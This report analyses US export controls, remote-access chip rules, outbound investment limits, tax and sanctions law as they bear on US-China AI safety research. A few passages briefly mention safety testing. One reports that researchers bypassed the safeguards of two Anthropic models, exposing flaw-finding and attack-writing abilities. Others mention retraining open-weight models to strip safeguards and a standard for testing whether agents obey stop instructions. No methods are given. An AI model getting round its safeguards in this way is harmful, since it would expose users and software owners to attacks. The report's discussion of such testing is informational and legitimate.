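The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earth minerals. After the two governments prolonged the truce, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Another part of the document has the suspension lasting "until" that date, and National Law Review expects the rule to return on 10 January itself, so it would be sensible to avoid sending anything the rule might restrict that day.

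Lawyers also disagree about which duties apply during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that the new duty to resolve unclear ownership continues. This seems wrong, because BIS suspended the amendments to the part of the EAR that contains that duty. The older duty not to ignore signs of diversion does continue. Anyone whose project with a Chinese spin-off will run past January 2027 should ask the spin-off for its list of shareholders now.

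### Work on technical standards

An American can work with Zhipu or BAAI on a safety standard more freely than she can help either one privately. EAR99 technology released for a public standard is not subject to the EAR, so Entity List restrictions don't apply to it.

BIS created this kind of exception to keep Americans influential in standards bodies. After it listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back in technical meetings that Huawei attended, for fear that explaining a proposal would count as an export. BIS permitted such disclosures to Huawei in 2020 and to listed organisations generally in 2022. The exception also benefits safety researchers.

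Suppose a working group in Beijing, with members from BAAI and Zhipu, is drafting a public standard for testing whether AI agents obey instructions to stop. An American may send the group her unpublished test procedure if it is designated EAR99 and she sends it for use in the draft. She may also answer the group's technical questions about it.

The exception would not cover a server for running the tests, a cyberattack tool on the Commerce Control List, or a private session the next morning in which she helps Zhipu improve its own agent for commercial reasons. Work that the exception covers can be hard to distinguish from such private help, because a company naturally asks how a proposed test applies to its product. She should keep the draft, the agenda and a note of why she sent each file.

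A private group of companies that writes a testing protocol and keeps it confidential has a weaker case for qualifying, since it does not intend to publish the protocol. This will sometimes be an obstacle for safety work, because evaluators often keep their test questions secret, and the secret part of a standard may not qualify even if it is the most useful part.

### China's laws against complying with foreign sanctions

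A foreign partner who stops working with BAAI to comply with US law may be sued in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Under Article 12, a Chinese party whose rights are infringed can ask a court to stop the conduct and award compensation.

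The law doesn't specify whether an Entity List restriction is such a measure, but Chinese officials regularly describe the list as a way to suppress Chinese companies, so a court could easily decide that it is. Article 12 makes no exception for people whose own government requires them to follow the restriction.

Other measures add to the risk.

- The Commerce Ministry's **blocking rules** of January 2021 deal with foreign laws that interfere with Chinese dealings with third countries. They would suit the case of a British institute that cuts off BAAI because of American re-export rules. The ministry can order people not to comply with the foreign law, and a Chinese party can sue someone who disobeys the order.
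- **Countermeasures** by the Chinese government can include visa bans, frozen property and a ban on dealings with people in China. Regulations of March 2025 make clear that the banned dealings can include cooperation in education, science and technology.
- The **unreliable entity list** is China's closest counterpart to the Entity List. China put 11 US organisations on it in April 2025 and barred them from trade with China and new investment there. It has since suspended those measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

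The supply-chain decrees of April 2026 could also expose a foreign company's staff to exit bans.

Suppose a Californian company had promised BAAI two years of updates to a private testing program. After the listing, it could not lawfully send another update without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. BAAI could sue in Beijing for its losses. If the company had an office and a bank account there, the court would have assets to seize. A university with no property in China would face much less risk, though its staff might hesitate to travel there.

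Claims of this kind seem to be rare so far. The best-known, in the Nanjing Maritime Court, reportedly concerned a foreign company that withheld payment from a Chinese engineering firm because of US sanctions. It ended in a settlement. A dispute over a research project would usually involve far less money, and BAAI would gain little from suing foreigners who still want to work with it.

The two legal systems conflict less if the foreign partner stops only what US law forbids. A company that suspends the software updates, applies for a licence and keeps its other commitments can at least show that it did no more than it had to. If it also cancels a lecture and removes BAAI's researchers from a joint paper, it stops activities that US law allows and makes BAAI's claim easier. The over-caution common in American universities therefore carries a legal risk in China.

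### Whether the listings damage safety cooperation

Critics reasonably object that the listings are too broad. The licence requirement covers even an unpublished filter that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens, although Americans would be safer if Zhipu used a good filter.

A second complaint is that other Chinese developers might conclude from the listings that taking part in safety work gains them nothing with the US government. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and BAAI had brought Western and Chinese scientists together, and the US government listed both within about a year. The complaint is plausible, but there is little sign so far that developers have drawn this conclusion. Chinese institutions founded an association for talks with foreign safety institutes in the month after Zhipu's listing, and Chinese experts have kept attending international meetings.

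The main argument for the listings is that AI research is dual-use, meaning that the same work has civilian and military applications. Once a laboratory with military customers has a method, outsiders cannot check which of its projects use it. On this view, exempting organisations that do safety work would be a mistake, because any military supplier could qualify by signing a pledge and holding a conference.

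This argument justifies listing an organisation that really does develop models and chips for the armed forces, whatever else it does. The public notices contain accusations without evidence, so we can't judge from them whether Zhipu and BAAI fit that description. The US government may have good intelligence that it cannot publish. The two organisations' denials don't settle this either, because neither, as reported, addresses the military claims in detail.

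The argument is a much weaker defence of covering everything. Keeping advanced chips from a military supplier has an obvious purpose, but withholding a pathogen filter from it protects nobody. Some entries under the EAR are already narrower, requiring licences only for certain items or allowing case-by-case review. The committee went further in the Indian case, removing two research centres and a minerals company from the list while keeping nuclear facilities that were outside international safeguards. It could promise case-by-case review for software whose main function is to prevent harm, and keep the presumption of denial for chips and general training methods. BIS would have to decide which software qualifies, and developers would try to stretch the definition. Every department on the committee, including Defense, would also have to vote for the change, which BIS does not seem to have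 proposed.

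## US controls on computing power and access to frontier models

A Chinese laboratory that is not on the Entity List can usually receive American evaluation code without a licence, but it cannot receive the advanced chips to run it on. Since November 2026, US law has also limited how much computing power Chinese companies may rent on such chips in other countries. No standing US rule controls who may use an American model over the internet. Developers decide that by contract, although the government overrode one developer's choice for 18 days in June 2026.

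### Why safety experiments need chips and strong models

Running a large model takes many chips even when its weights are free. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fill 2 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so a tester needs at least 25 H100s to hold the model, and in practice perhaps four servers with eight chips each. Retraining a model to test whether its safeguards can be removed takes more memory than asking it questions.

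Access to the strongest models matters because new dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. Researchers also use strong models as tools, for example to grade thousands of answers or to play the attacker in a test. An API is enough for most of this work, though not for studying a model's internal calculations.

### The chip rules for China

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that exporters need a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Macau, or to an entity headquartered there, wherever it operates. The controls depend mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. BIS announced the main threshold, 4,800, in October 2023, according to Mondaq. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a foundation would need a licence to give a Beijing university a single server of eight H100s. BIS does license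 some chips for China. Under conditions it set in January 2026, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, according to the Federal Register. The Chinese recipient must also screen its remote users to keep out prohibited parties, which seems to exclude BAAI and Zhipu.

### The remote access rule

Under these controls, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS reviews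 applications case by case. The only notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates how many chips would exceed it.

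| Chip | TPP of one chip | 12,000,000 divided by that figure | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.6 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |

This is a small cluster for a company that trains frontier models but a very large one for a safety group. The 32 H100s in the earlier example are about 4 percent of the threshold.

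The rule adds up the capacity of **linked data centres**, so a cloud company can't stay below the threshold just by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. Much of a large cloud company's network could fit that description, in which case its Chinese customers in Frankfurt and Tokyo would count together.

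The rule also requires suppliers, such as companies selling servers, to obtain evidence of a data centre's own checks on who rents its computing power and who owns those renters. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The control also covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the control applies when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese entities. A Singaporean institute that trained a model for a Beijing laboratory would therefore have to count that work, though the work would rarely use close to 758 chips.

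A data centre may also need a licence long after it bought its chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer if the centre starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold. Centres that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

### Small grants of cloud credits

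If a foundation gave a university group in Beijing $50,000 in cloud computing credits, and an hour on one H100 cost $2.50, the credits would buy 20,000 hours, enough to run eight chips for about 104 days. Eight H100s have a combined TPP of 126,656, roughly 1 percent of the threshold, so the grant would not trigger section 744.24 by itself.

The threshold seems to measure how much capacity customers can use at once, though, not how long they use it. If the group spent the same credits on 758 chips at once, the credits would last about 26 hours and the group would exceed the threshold. The rule also counts all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries together, so a centre that already rents 755 H100s to Chinese companies would exceed the limit by renting eight more to a small non-profit, if non-profits count.

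In either case, whoever supplies or operates the hardware is responsible for getting a licence. A foundation that only pays for the computing does not export chips, though it should expect questions about the group's ownership. The greater risk for small users is probably that cloud companies will turn away all Chinese customers because that is cheaper than counting the chips each one uses.

An older control could be a bigger obstacle for a small dedicated facility. BIS now says that section 744.23, a 2023 rule, already required a licence for chips going to a data centre abroad if one Chinese entity used more than half of its computing power. That test has no 12,000,000 threshold. On this reading, 16 H100s in a rented room in Singapore could need a licence if they mainly served a Beijing group, while the same group might not need one to use 100 H100s in a huge commercial data centre. National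 Law Review mocks the claim that the ban existed all along, since the 2023 text did not say it covered rented computing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved parties. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. Singapore has been a convenient place for Chinese and foreign researchers to meet, but a local safety institute without an American parent will now find it harder to buy its own advanced chips.

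### Universities, non-profits and data centres in the United States

A Chinese university may or may not count towards the threshold. The operative text refers to "companies", which does not ordinarily include universities such as Tsinghua. But the Bureau of Industry and Security seems to use "companies" and "entity" for the same group in the rule's preamble, and Jones Day reads the rule as covering entities generally. The older controls on chips use "entity" throughout, and that word plainly includes universities and non-profit laboratories.

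A university could reasonably argue that BIS knew the broader word and chose the narrower one for the binding text. But the rule's purpose supports the broader reading, since a model trained at a university can be as useful to an army as one trained at a company. A data centre has little to gain from testing the narrower reading and will probably count everyone. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so a university or foundation could ask it to settle the question and to exempt small allocations for research.

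The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips installed in the United States have not left the country. A Chinese company may rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering a requirement that would apply in Frankfurt, even if one American company owns both sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that American operators get no exception for their centres abroad. It is less clear how an operator should count if it links an American site with a foreign one.

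For a university group in Beijing that is not on the Entity List, the main possibilities look like this:

| Arrangement | Does someone need a US licence for the computing power? |
|---|---|
| Shipping the group a server with eight H100s | Yes |
| Renting it eight H100s in Virginia | No |
| Renting it eight H100s in a large data centre in Frankfurt | Not because of this grant alone, but the chips may count towards the centre's total |
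| Buying 16 H100s for a room in Singapore that the group mainly uses | Probably |
| Running its tests on a London institute's own chips and sending back the scores | No, at this scale |

### Doubts about the government's authority

In a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that providing computing power was not an export. Its reason was that a cloud company sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule.

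The central requirement is probably the most legally secure part of the rule, because it regulates sales of physical chips according to what the buyer will do with them, and BIS has long controlled exports by end use. The duty on existing data centres has a weaker legal basis, because no new chips have moved and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule's origin is also unusual. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. That may reflect disagreement inside the government, but it does not make the rule less binding.

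### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. It followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

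On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where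 there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model through an API as an export, which contradicts BIS's earlier position on cloud software. The user receives answers but no weights or source code. Calling the model itself "technology" is also difficult, because under the EAR technology must relate to some item, and the letter did not identify one. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, so it is a poor basis for denying access to a Canadian.

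Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry would justify a narrower order much better than one covering every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to set aside the order, but the government withdrew it within weeks, which may leave the court little to decide. If so, the Commerce Department could issue a similar order without a ruling against the first.

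The case showed that foreign researchers can lose access to an American model within a day, for reasons unrelated to their work or to China. A British team testing Fable 5 would have lost access on 12 June. So would a Japanese postdoctoral researcher in California, much as under the deemed-export rule, and Americans lost access too. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Independent safety testers were not mentioned as a group. A team that depends on a closed model would be wise to save the model's outputs as it goes and to design its study so that it can repeat the main tests on an open model.

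### Closed weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on advanced closed model weights. BIS did not enforce the control and removed it in November 2026. It also removed a companion rule for some weights produced abroad, so no entry on the Commerce Control List now covers model weights as such.

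Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. Most are now probably EAR99, so an American developer could send a test copy to an unlisted university in China without a licence, but not to BAAI, which is listed. Few developers would want to send a valuable model to either. The government can quickly restore a control, either on one company by letter or on the whole industry by adding an entry to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might use a holding category it keeps for technologies it has not yet classified. With that approach, all developers would at least know where the limit lay.

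### The developers' own bans

For Chinese researchers, the first barrier to using US frontier models is usually a company's terms of service rather than US law. OpenAI does not offer its API in China and began blocking traffic from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. That policy would bar a testing company in Singapore with a Chinese company as its majority owner from using Claude, even though no US rule forbids it to query the model.

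These bans are contractual, so a user who evades one can lose the account or face a claim for breach, but has not committed an export offence merely by sending prompts. The developer can also make exceptions without asking BIS, for instance to let a Chinese university test a new model's safeguards before release. Nationality matters less than under the June order. A Chinese citizen at Oxford can normally use the models, because the terms depend on where the user is and who owns the organisation.

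A researcher in California who runs prompts for a colleague in Beijing should first read the model developer's terms of use. Sharing results for a joint paper is quite different from sharing a password. Developers also commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Sending a large set of answers to a Chinese developer could breach that term even if the purpose was safety.

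Chinese testers cannot openly query the leading American models through their APIs, so they have to rely on the developers' published safety reports or on foreign colleagues. Foreign testers, by contrast, can query many closed Chinese models through APIs, and China's draft export controls would mostly not restrict that access.

### Testing open weights

Neither side needs the other's permission to study models with open weights. The US and British governments could test Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot AI. A laboratory in Beijing can download gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Published weights are outside the EAR, so even BAAI is allowed to have them. A developer that later changes its policy, or receives a letter from the Commerce Department, cannot recall copies already downloaded.

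Published weights are also better than an API for some experiments. Chinese and foreign researchers can run the same tests on an identical file and check each other's results without worrying that the developer has quietly updated the model in between. But a two-trillion-parameter model still needs 25 or more H100s, which a group in London can rent far more easily than one in Beijing. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese researchers can study their weaknesses only at second hand. Foreigners are better placed for now because the leading Chinese developers publish so many of their weights, but that would change if Beijing used its planned licences to slow the releases.

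## US rules on investment, grants and sanctions

US law treats a payment to a Chinese AI group largely according to what the payer gets in return. An American foundation can usually give a group $400,000 as a grant. If the foundation buys shares with the same money, it may have to report the deal to the Treasury, and some of these deals are illegal. Tax law and the terms of federal research awards add conditions, and sanctions can block a payment in any form.

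### The outbound investment programme

The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) contains the program's rules, which carry out an executive order of August 2023. The order addressed both the money American investors provide and the "intangible benefits" they bring that help a company succeed, such as business contacts and management advice.

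The programme binds US persons. Mondaq's *Compliance Deadline Approaches For New Regs Targeting U.S. Investment In Chinese AI* explains that the term includes anyone in the United States, even temporarily, so it covers a British researcher who buys into a Beijing start-up while visiting Boston. US persons must also report certain deals by foreign companies they control and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American partner in a Paris fund may not use her position to steer the fund into a deal the rules would forbid her to make herself.

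Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the transactions that count:

- buying shares, or a right to acquire shares later;
- lending money on terms that let the lender convert the debt into shares or give it rights like a shareholder's;
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese party that will do work the rules cover;
- setting up or expanding a business in China that will do such work;
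- buying a stake in a non-US fund that is likely to invest in such companies.

The programme does not cover ordinary sales of goods and services, technology licences or consulting. It also excepts small holdings of publicly traded shares that carry no special rights. Zhipu sold shares on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026, and an American may buy a small number of its shares under this exception even though the company is on the Entity List.

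The Treasury does not approve deals one by one or publish a list of companies to avoid, as Mondaq's *Treasury's New Outbound Investment Security Program Rule* (2025) points out. Investors therefore have to find out for themselves what a Chinese company does.

### Which AI work the current rules cover

An investment in a Chinese AI developer is prohibited, notifiable or unrestricted, depending on what the company's AI system is for and how much computation was used to train it. An investor may make a notifiable investment but must normally tell the Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

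| The company develops an AI system that is | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Intended, or designed exclusively, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed partly for one of those military, intelligence or surveillance uses | Notifiable |
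| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable |
| None of these | Unrestricted |

An investor can estimate the computation used to train an ordinary language model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just under the lowest threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23, which makes an investment in its developer notifiable. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese model released by October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold for a ban.

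Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A start-up that builds an AI agent for this purpose is therefore in the notifiable group, however small its model is. One that only runs ordinary scripts on other companies' models may not be developing an AI system.

An otherwise notifiable investment becomes prohibited if the company is on certain US lists, including the Entity List. This would normally rule out a private stake in a BAAI spin-off that BIS has listed by name.

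It can be hard to tell whether a company "develops" AI when it builds on someone else's model. In 2025 the Treasury asked Benchmark Capital, a Californian venture firm, about its $75 million investment in Manus. Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025) describes two unresolved questions: whether Manus developed models or only built products on existing ones, and whether it was a Chinese company, given that its parent was in the Cayman Islands and its staff were in four countries.

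The first penalty under the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program shows that even small deals can lead to fines. In April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the Treasury, which found the deal through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000. The investment itself seems to have been lawful, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The current rules have no general minimum deal size for notification, and the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

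### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write regulations under the Act, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Treasury published a proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The law firm Torys, in *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026), expects the new rules to take effect by March 2027. The existing rules apply until the new ones take effect, and would continue to govern deals made before then.

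The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and the tests of purpose, and bar US persons from making a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence", although it sounds as if it means machines far cleverer than people. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one.

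The ban would therefore affect ordinary AI companies, and the proposed definitions broaden it further. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that a system would include any application or tool that runs on a model, as well as any agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another firm's model would count as a developer. The only express exception is for using an off-the-shelf system internally and non-commercially.

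Many safety evaluators build such harnesses. A Beijing start-up that sells tests in which one model attacks another would probably count as a developer under the proposal, even if it had never trained a model. A start-up that tests for biological dangers could also fall under a new ban on biotechnology, which covers some computer tools for assessing biological systems.

The Treasury argues that no single measure now distinguishes advanced models and that their uses have become harder to separate. This has some merit, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation. But it supports updating the thresholds more than it supports applying the same rules to a translation app and a frontier laboratory. The Treasury has asked for comments on alternatives, so the final rule could be narrower.

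The proposal would exempt investments of up to $50,000 over 12 months, but the exemption would not cover AI investments, because it applies only to notifiable investments and AI investments would no longer be notifiable. An investor could ask for a national interest exemption. They could also ask the Treasury for non-binding advice on a specific deal whose main terms are already in a binding document, but the Treasury could decline.

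### Four ways to support the same work

Take a small company in Beijing that builds AI agents to find flaws in software. It is not on any US list and has no military customers. An American foundation or university that wants to support it would face these rules:

| Form of support | Rules in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A charitable grant, with nothing in return | Not covered | Not covered |
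| A paid research contract | Not covered | Not covered if it stands alone |
| Shares or a convertible loan | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A joint laboratory, organised as a jointly owned company, that builds such agents | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A joint laboratory under a contract, with each side paying its own costs | Probably not covered | Uncertain |

A **charitable grant** is outside the programme because it buys no shares, creates no debt and forms no business. That changes if the grant gives the foundation a right to shares. Some foundations also make "programme-related investments", which are loans or share purchases for a charitable purpose. US tax law treats these much like grants, but the investment rules treat the share purchases like any others.

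A **paid research contract** is a purchase of services, so if the foundation pays the company to test six models and report the results, it has made no investment. The contract should not include an option to buy shares, because the rules forbid arrangements meant to evade them. The proposal's exception for ordinary commercial contracts would not cover a contract that transfers technology or technical knowledge alongside a covered investment.

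The rules apply most clearly to an equity stake. Because the company's agents are meant for cybersecurity, an investor must currently notify the Treasury, and the proposal would ban the investment.

A **joint laboratory** is harder to classify. Two professors who share a laboratory name, a website and a research plan have probably not formed a joint venture in the business sense, but their institutions may have if they pool money, appoint a common board and divide the income. Holland & Knight note that the proposal would cover joint ventures "whether or not a new entity is formed", so a laboratory could be covered even without a separate company. A university with a joint laboratory has good reason to ask the Treasury for a clearer definition.

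These results are the same whether or not the money makes AI safer. The Treasury can check share ownership from documents, but motives are difficult to verify. Investors also have a financial reason to help a company grow, and the programme is partly meant to stop that help. These reasons justify treating investments differently from grants fairly well for a venture fund. The distinction makes less sense for a foundation that wants a small stake and a board seat to press for better safeguards, since it could lawfully give the same company several million dollars and ask for nothing in return.

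### What tax law requires of a US foundation

A foundation that makes a grant must still satisfy US tax law. Most large grant-makers are private foundations, which are funded by one family, person or company. They can usually fund a foreign organisation through either of two procedures.

The first is an **equivalency determination**, in which a qualified tax adviser examines the organisation's charter, finances and activities and concludes in writing that it would qualify as a public charity if it were American. For example, there must be no way for its assets to pass to private owners. A determination is useful for a foundation that expects to make several grants to the same Chinese non-profit.

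The other is **expenditure responsibility**, under which the foundation supervises a particular grant. It must:

1. look into the recipient's history and management before paying;
2. sign an agreement under which the recipient will use the money only for the stated charitable purpose, repay anything it misuses and keep records;
3. obtain reports on the spending at least once a year;
4. report the grant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in its own annual return.

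A company cannot pass the equivalency test, but it can receive a grant under expenditure responsibility if it keeps the money in a separate fund for the charitable project. US tax law is more flexible here than China's Overseas NGO Law, which does not let a company be the partner for a temporary activity.

A foundation may find it even easier to fund a public university such as Tsinghua, because US regulations exempt grants to foreign governments and their agencies from expenditure responsibility if the purpose is exclusively charitable. The foundation's lawyers would need to conclude that the university counts as part of the state. For fellowships to individual researchers, the IRS must approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance.

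If a foundation pays $100,000 without following the required procedure, it owes a tax of 20 percent, or $20,000. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment can owe 5 percent personally. If the foundation does not correct the mistake, it owes a further tax of 100 percent.

Public charities, which raise money from many donors, do not have to use these procedures for grants from their general funds, but they must keep control of the money and be able to show that it served a charitable purpose. An American who gives directly to a group in Beijing normally cannot deduct the gift. She can deduct a gift to an American intermediary such as Give2Asia, as long as the intermediary makes its own decision about the grant.

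The agreement for an expenditure-responsibility grant must also bar the recipient from using the money to influence legislation. A Beijing group could use such a grant to measure how often models help with cyberattacks, but not to campaign for a law against releasing those models. China's ban on foreign-funded political activity also discourages the group from campaigning.

### Conditions on federal research money

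An American professor with a federal grant may face limits on work with Chinese colleagues even if the colleagues receive none of the money. These limits vary by agency.

Federal research agencies generally require applicants to disclose other support for their research, including help in kind. If a university in Beijing gives a Californian professor free computing time for her safety experiments, she usually has to report it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars federal research money for anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". In these schemes, a foreign body pays or rewards a researcher for acts such as transferring intellectual property without permission or setting up a laboratory abroad in breach of a federal award. The act protects ordinary conference talks, publications and joint research, unless certain listed institutions or programmes fund or organise them.

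Some agencies go further:

- **NASA** may not spend its budget on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it or the agency obtains a special certification. The same restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment, applies to the White House science office, so it can affect official talks on AI as well as space research.
- **The National Institutes of Health**, which fund medical research, announced in May 2025 that they would stop making awards in which an American grantee passes money to a foreign partner until they had a new system for tracking it. They had already closed their controlled-access databases to institutions in China.
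- **The Pentagon** reviews the foreign ties of researchers it plans to fund. It keeps a separate list of foreign institutions that it associates with improper technology transfer, and a recent link to one of them can lead it to demand changes or refuse the award.

The House of Representatives' version of the defence act for 2026 included a stricter rule that would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with people or institutions tied to China or other adversaries. The final act left this rule out.

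For a professor planning a joint safety study, it is often easiest if each side funds its own share of the work. She should still tell her university's research office before work begins, because failing to disclose the collaboration can cause more trouble than the collaboration itself.

The US-China science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, gives AI work little support. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, starting from that August, and narrowed it to basic research. The State Department said the renewed agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The White House's February 2024 list of those technologies includes AI, along with techniques for improving AI safety. Government scientists therefore cannot expect to use the agreement as a basis for joint work on safety techniques. However, the agreement covers cooperation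 between government agencies and does not forbid American universities to work with Chinese ones.

### Three lists often confused with the Entity List

The Entity List restricts what people send to an organisation. Three other US lists have different effects, and a company may be on several of them.

| List | What it forbids | Chinese AI organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), its blocking list | Almost all dealings by US persons, including payments and services; any property under US control is frozen | None of the main research partners appears to be on it |
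| The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk, Yitu and Sugon, among others |
| The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list | Pentagon contracts with the companies | Huawei, and Tencent since January 2025 |

The **SDN list** imposes the most severe restrictions. An American foundation may not pay a listed organisation for anything without a licence, and the ban also covers any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Zhipu and Concordia AI do not appear to be on the list. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the COINS Act also lets the president sanction certain foreign persons with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. Several Chinese AI companies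 sell surveillance systems, so the number of blocked organisations could grow.

The **securities list** allows most cooperation. An American may attend a workshop with SenseTime's researchers and write a paper with them, but may not buy the company's shares in Hong Kong. The list does not cover SenseTime's subsidiaries unless the Treasury names them.

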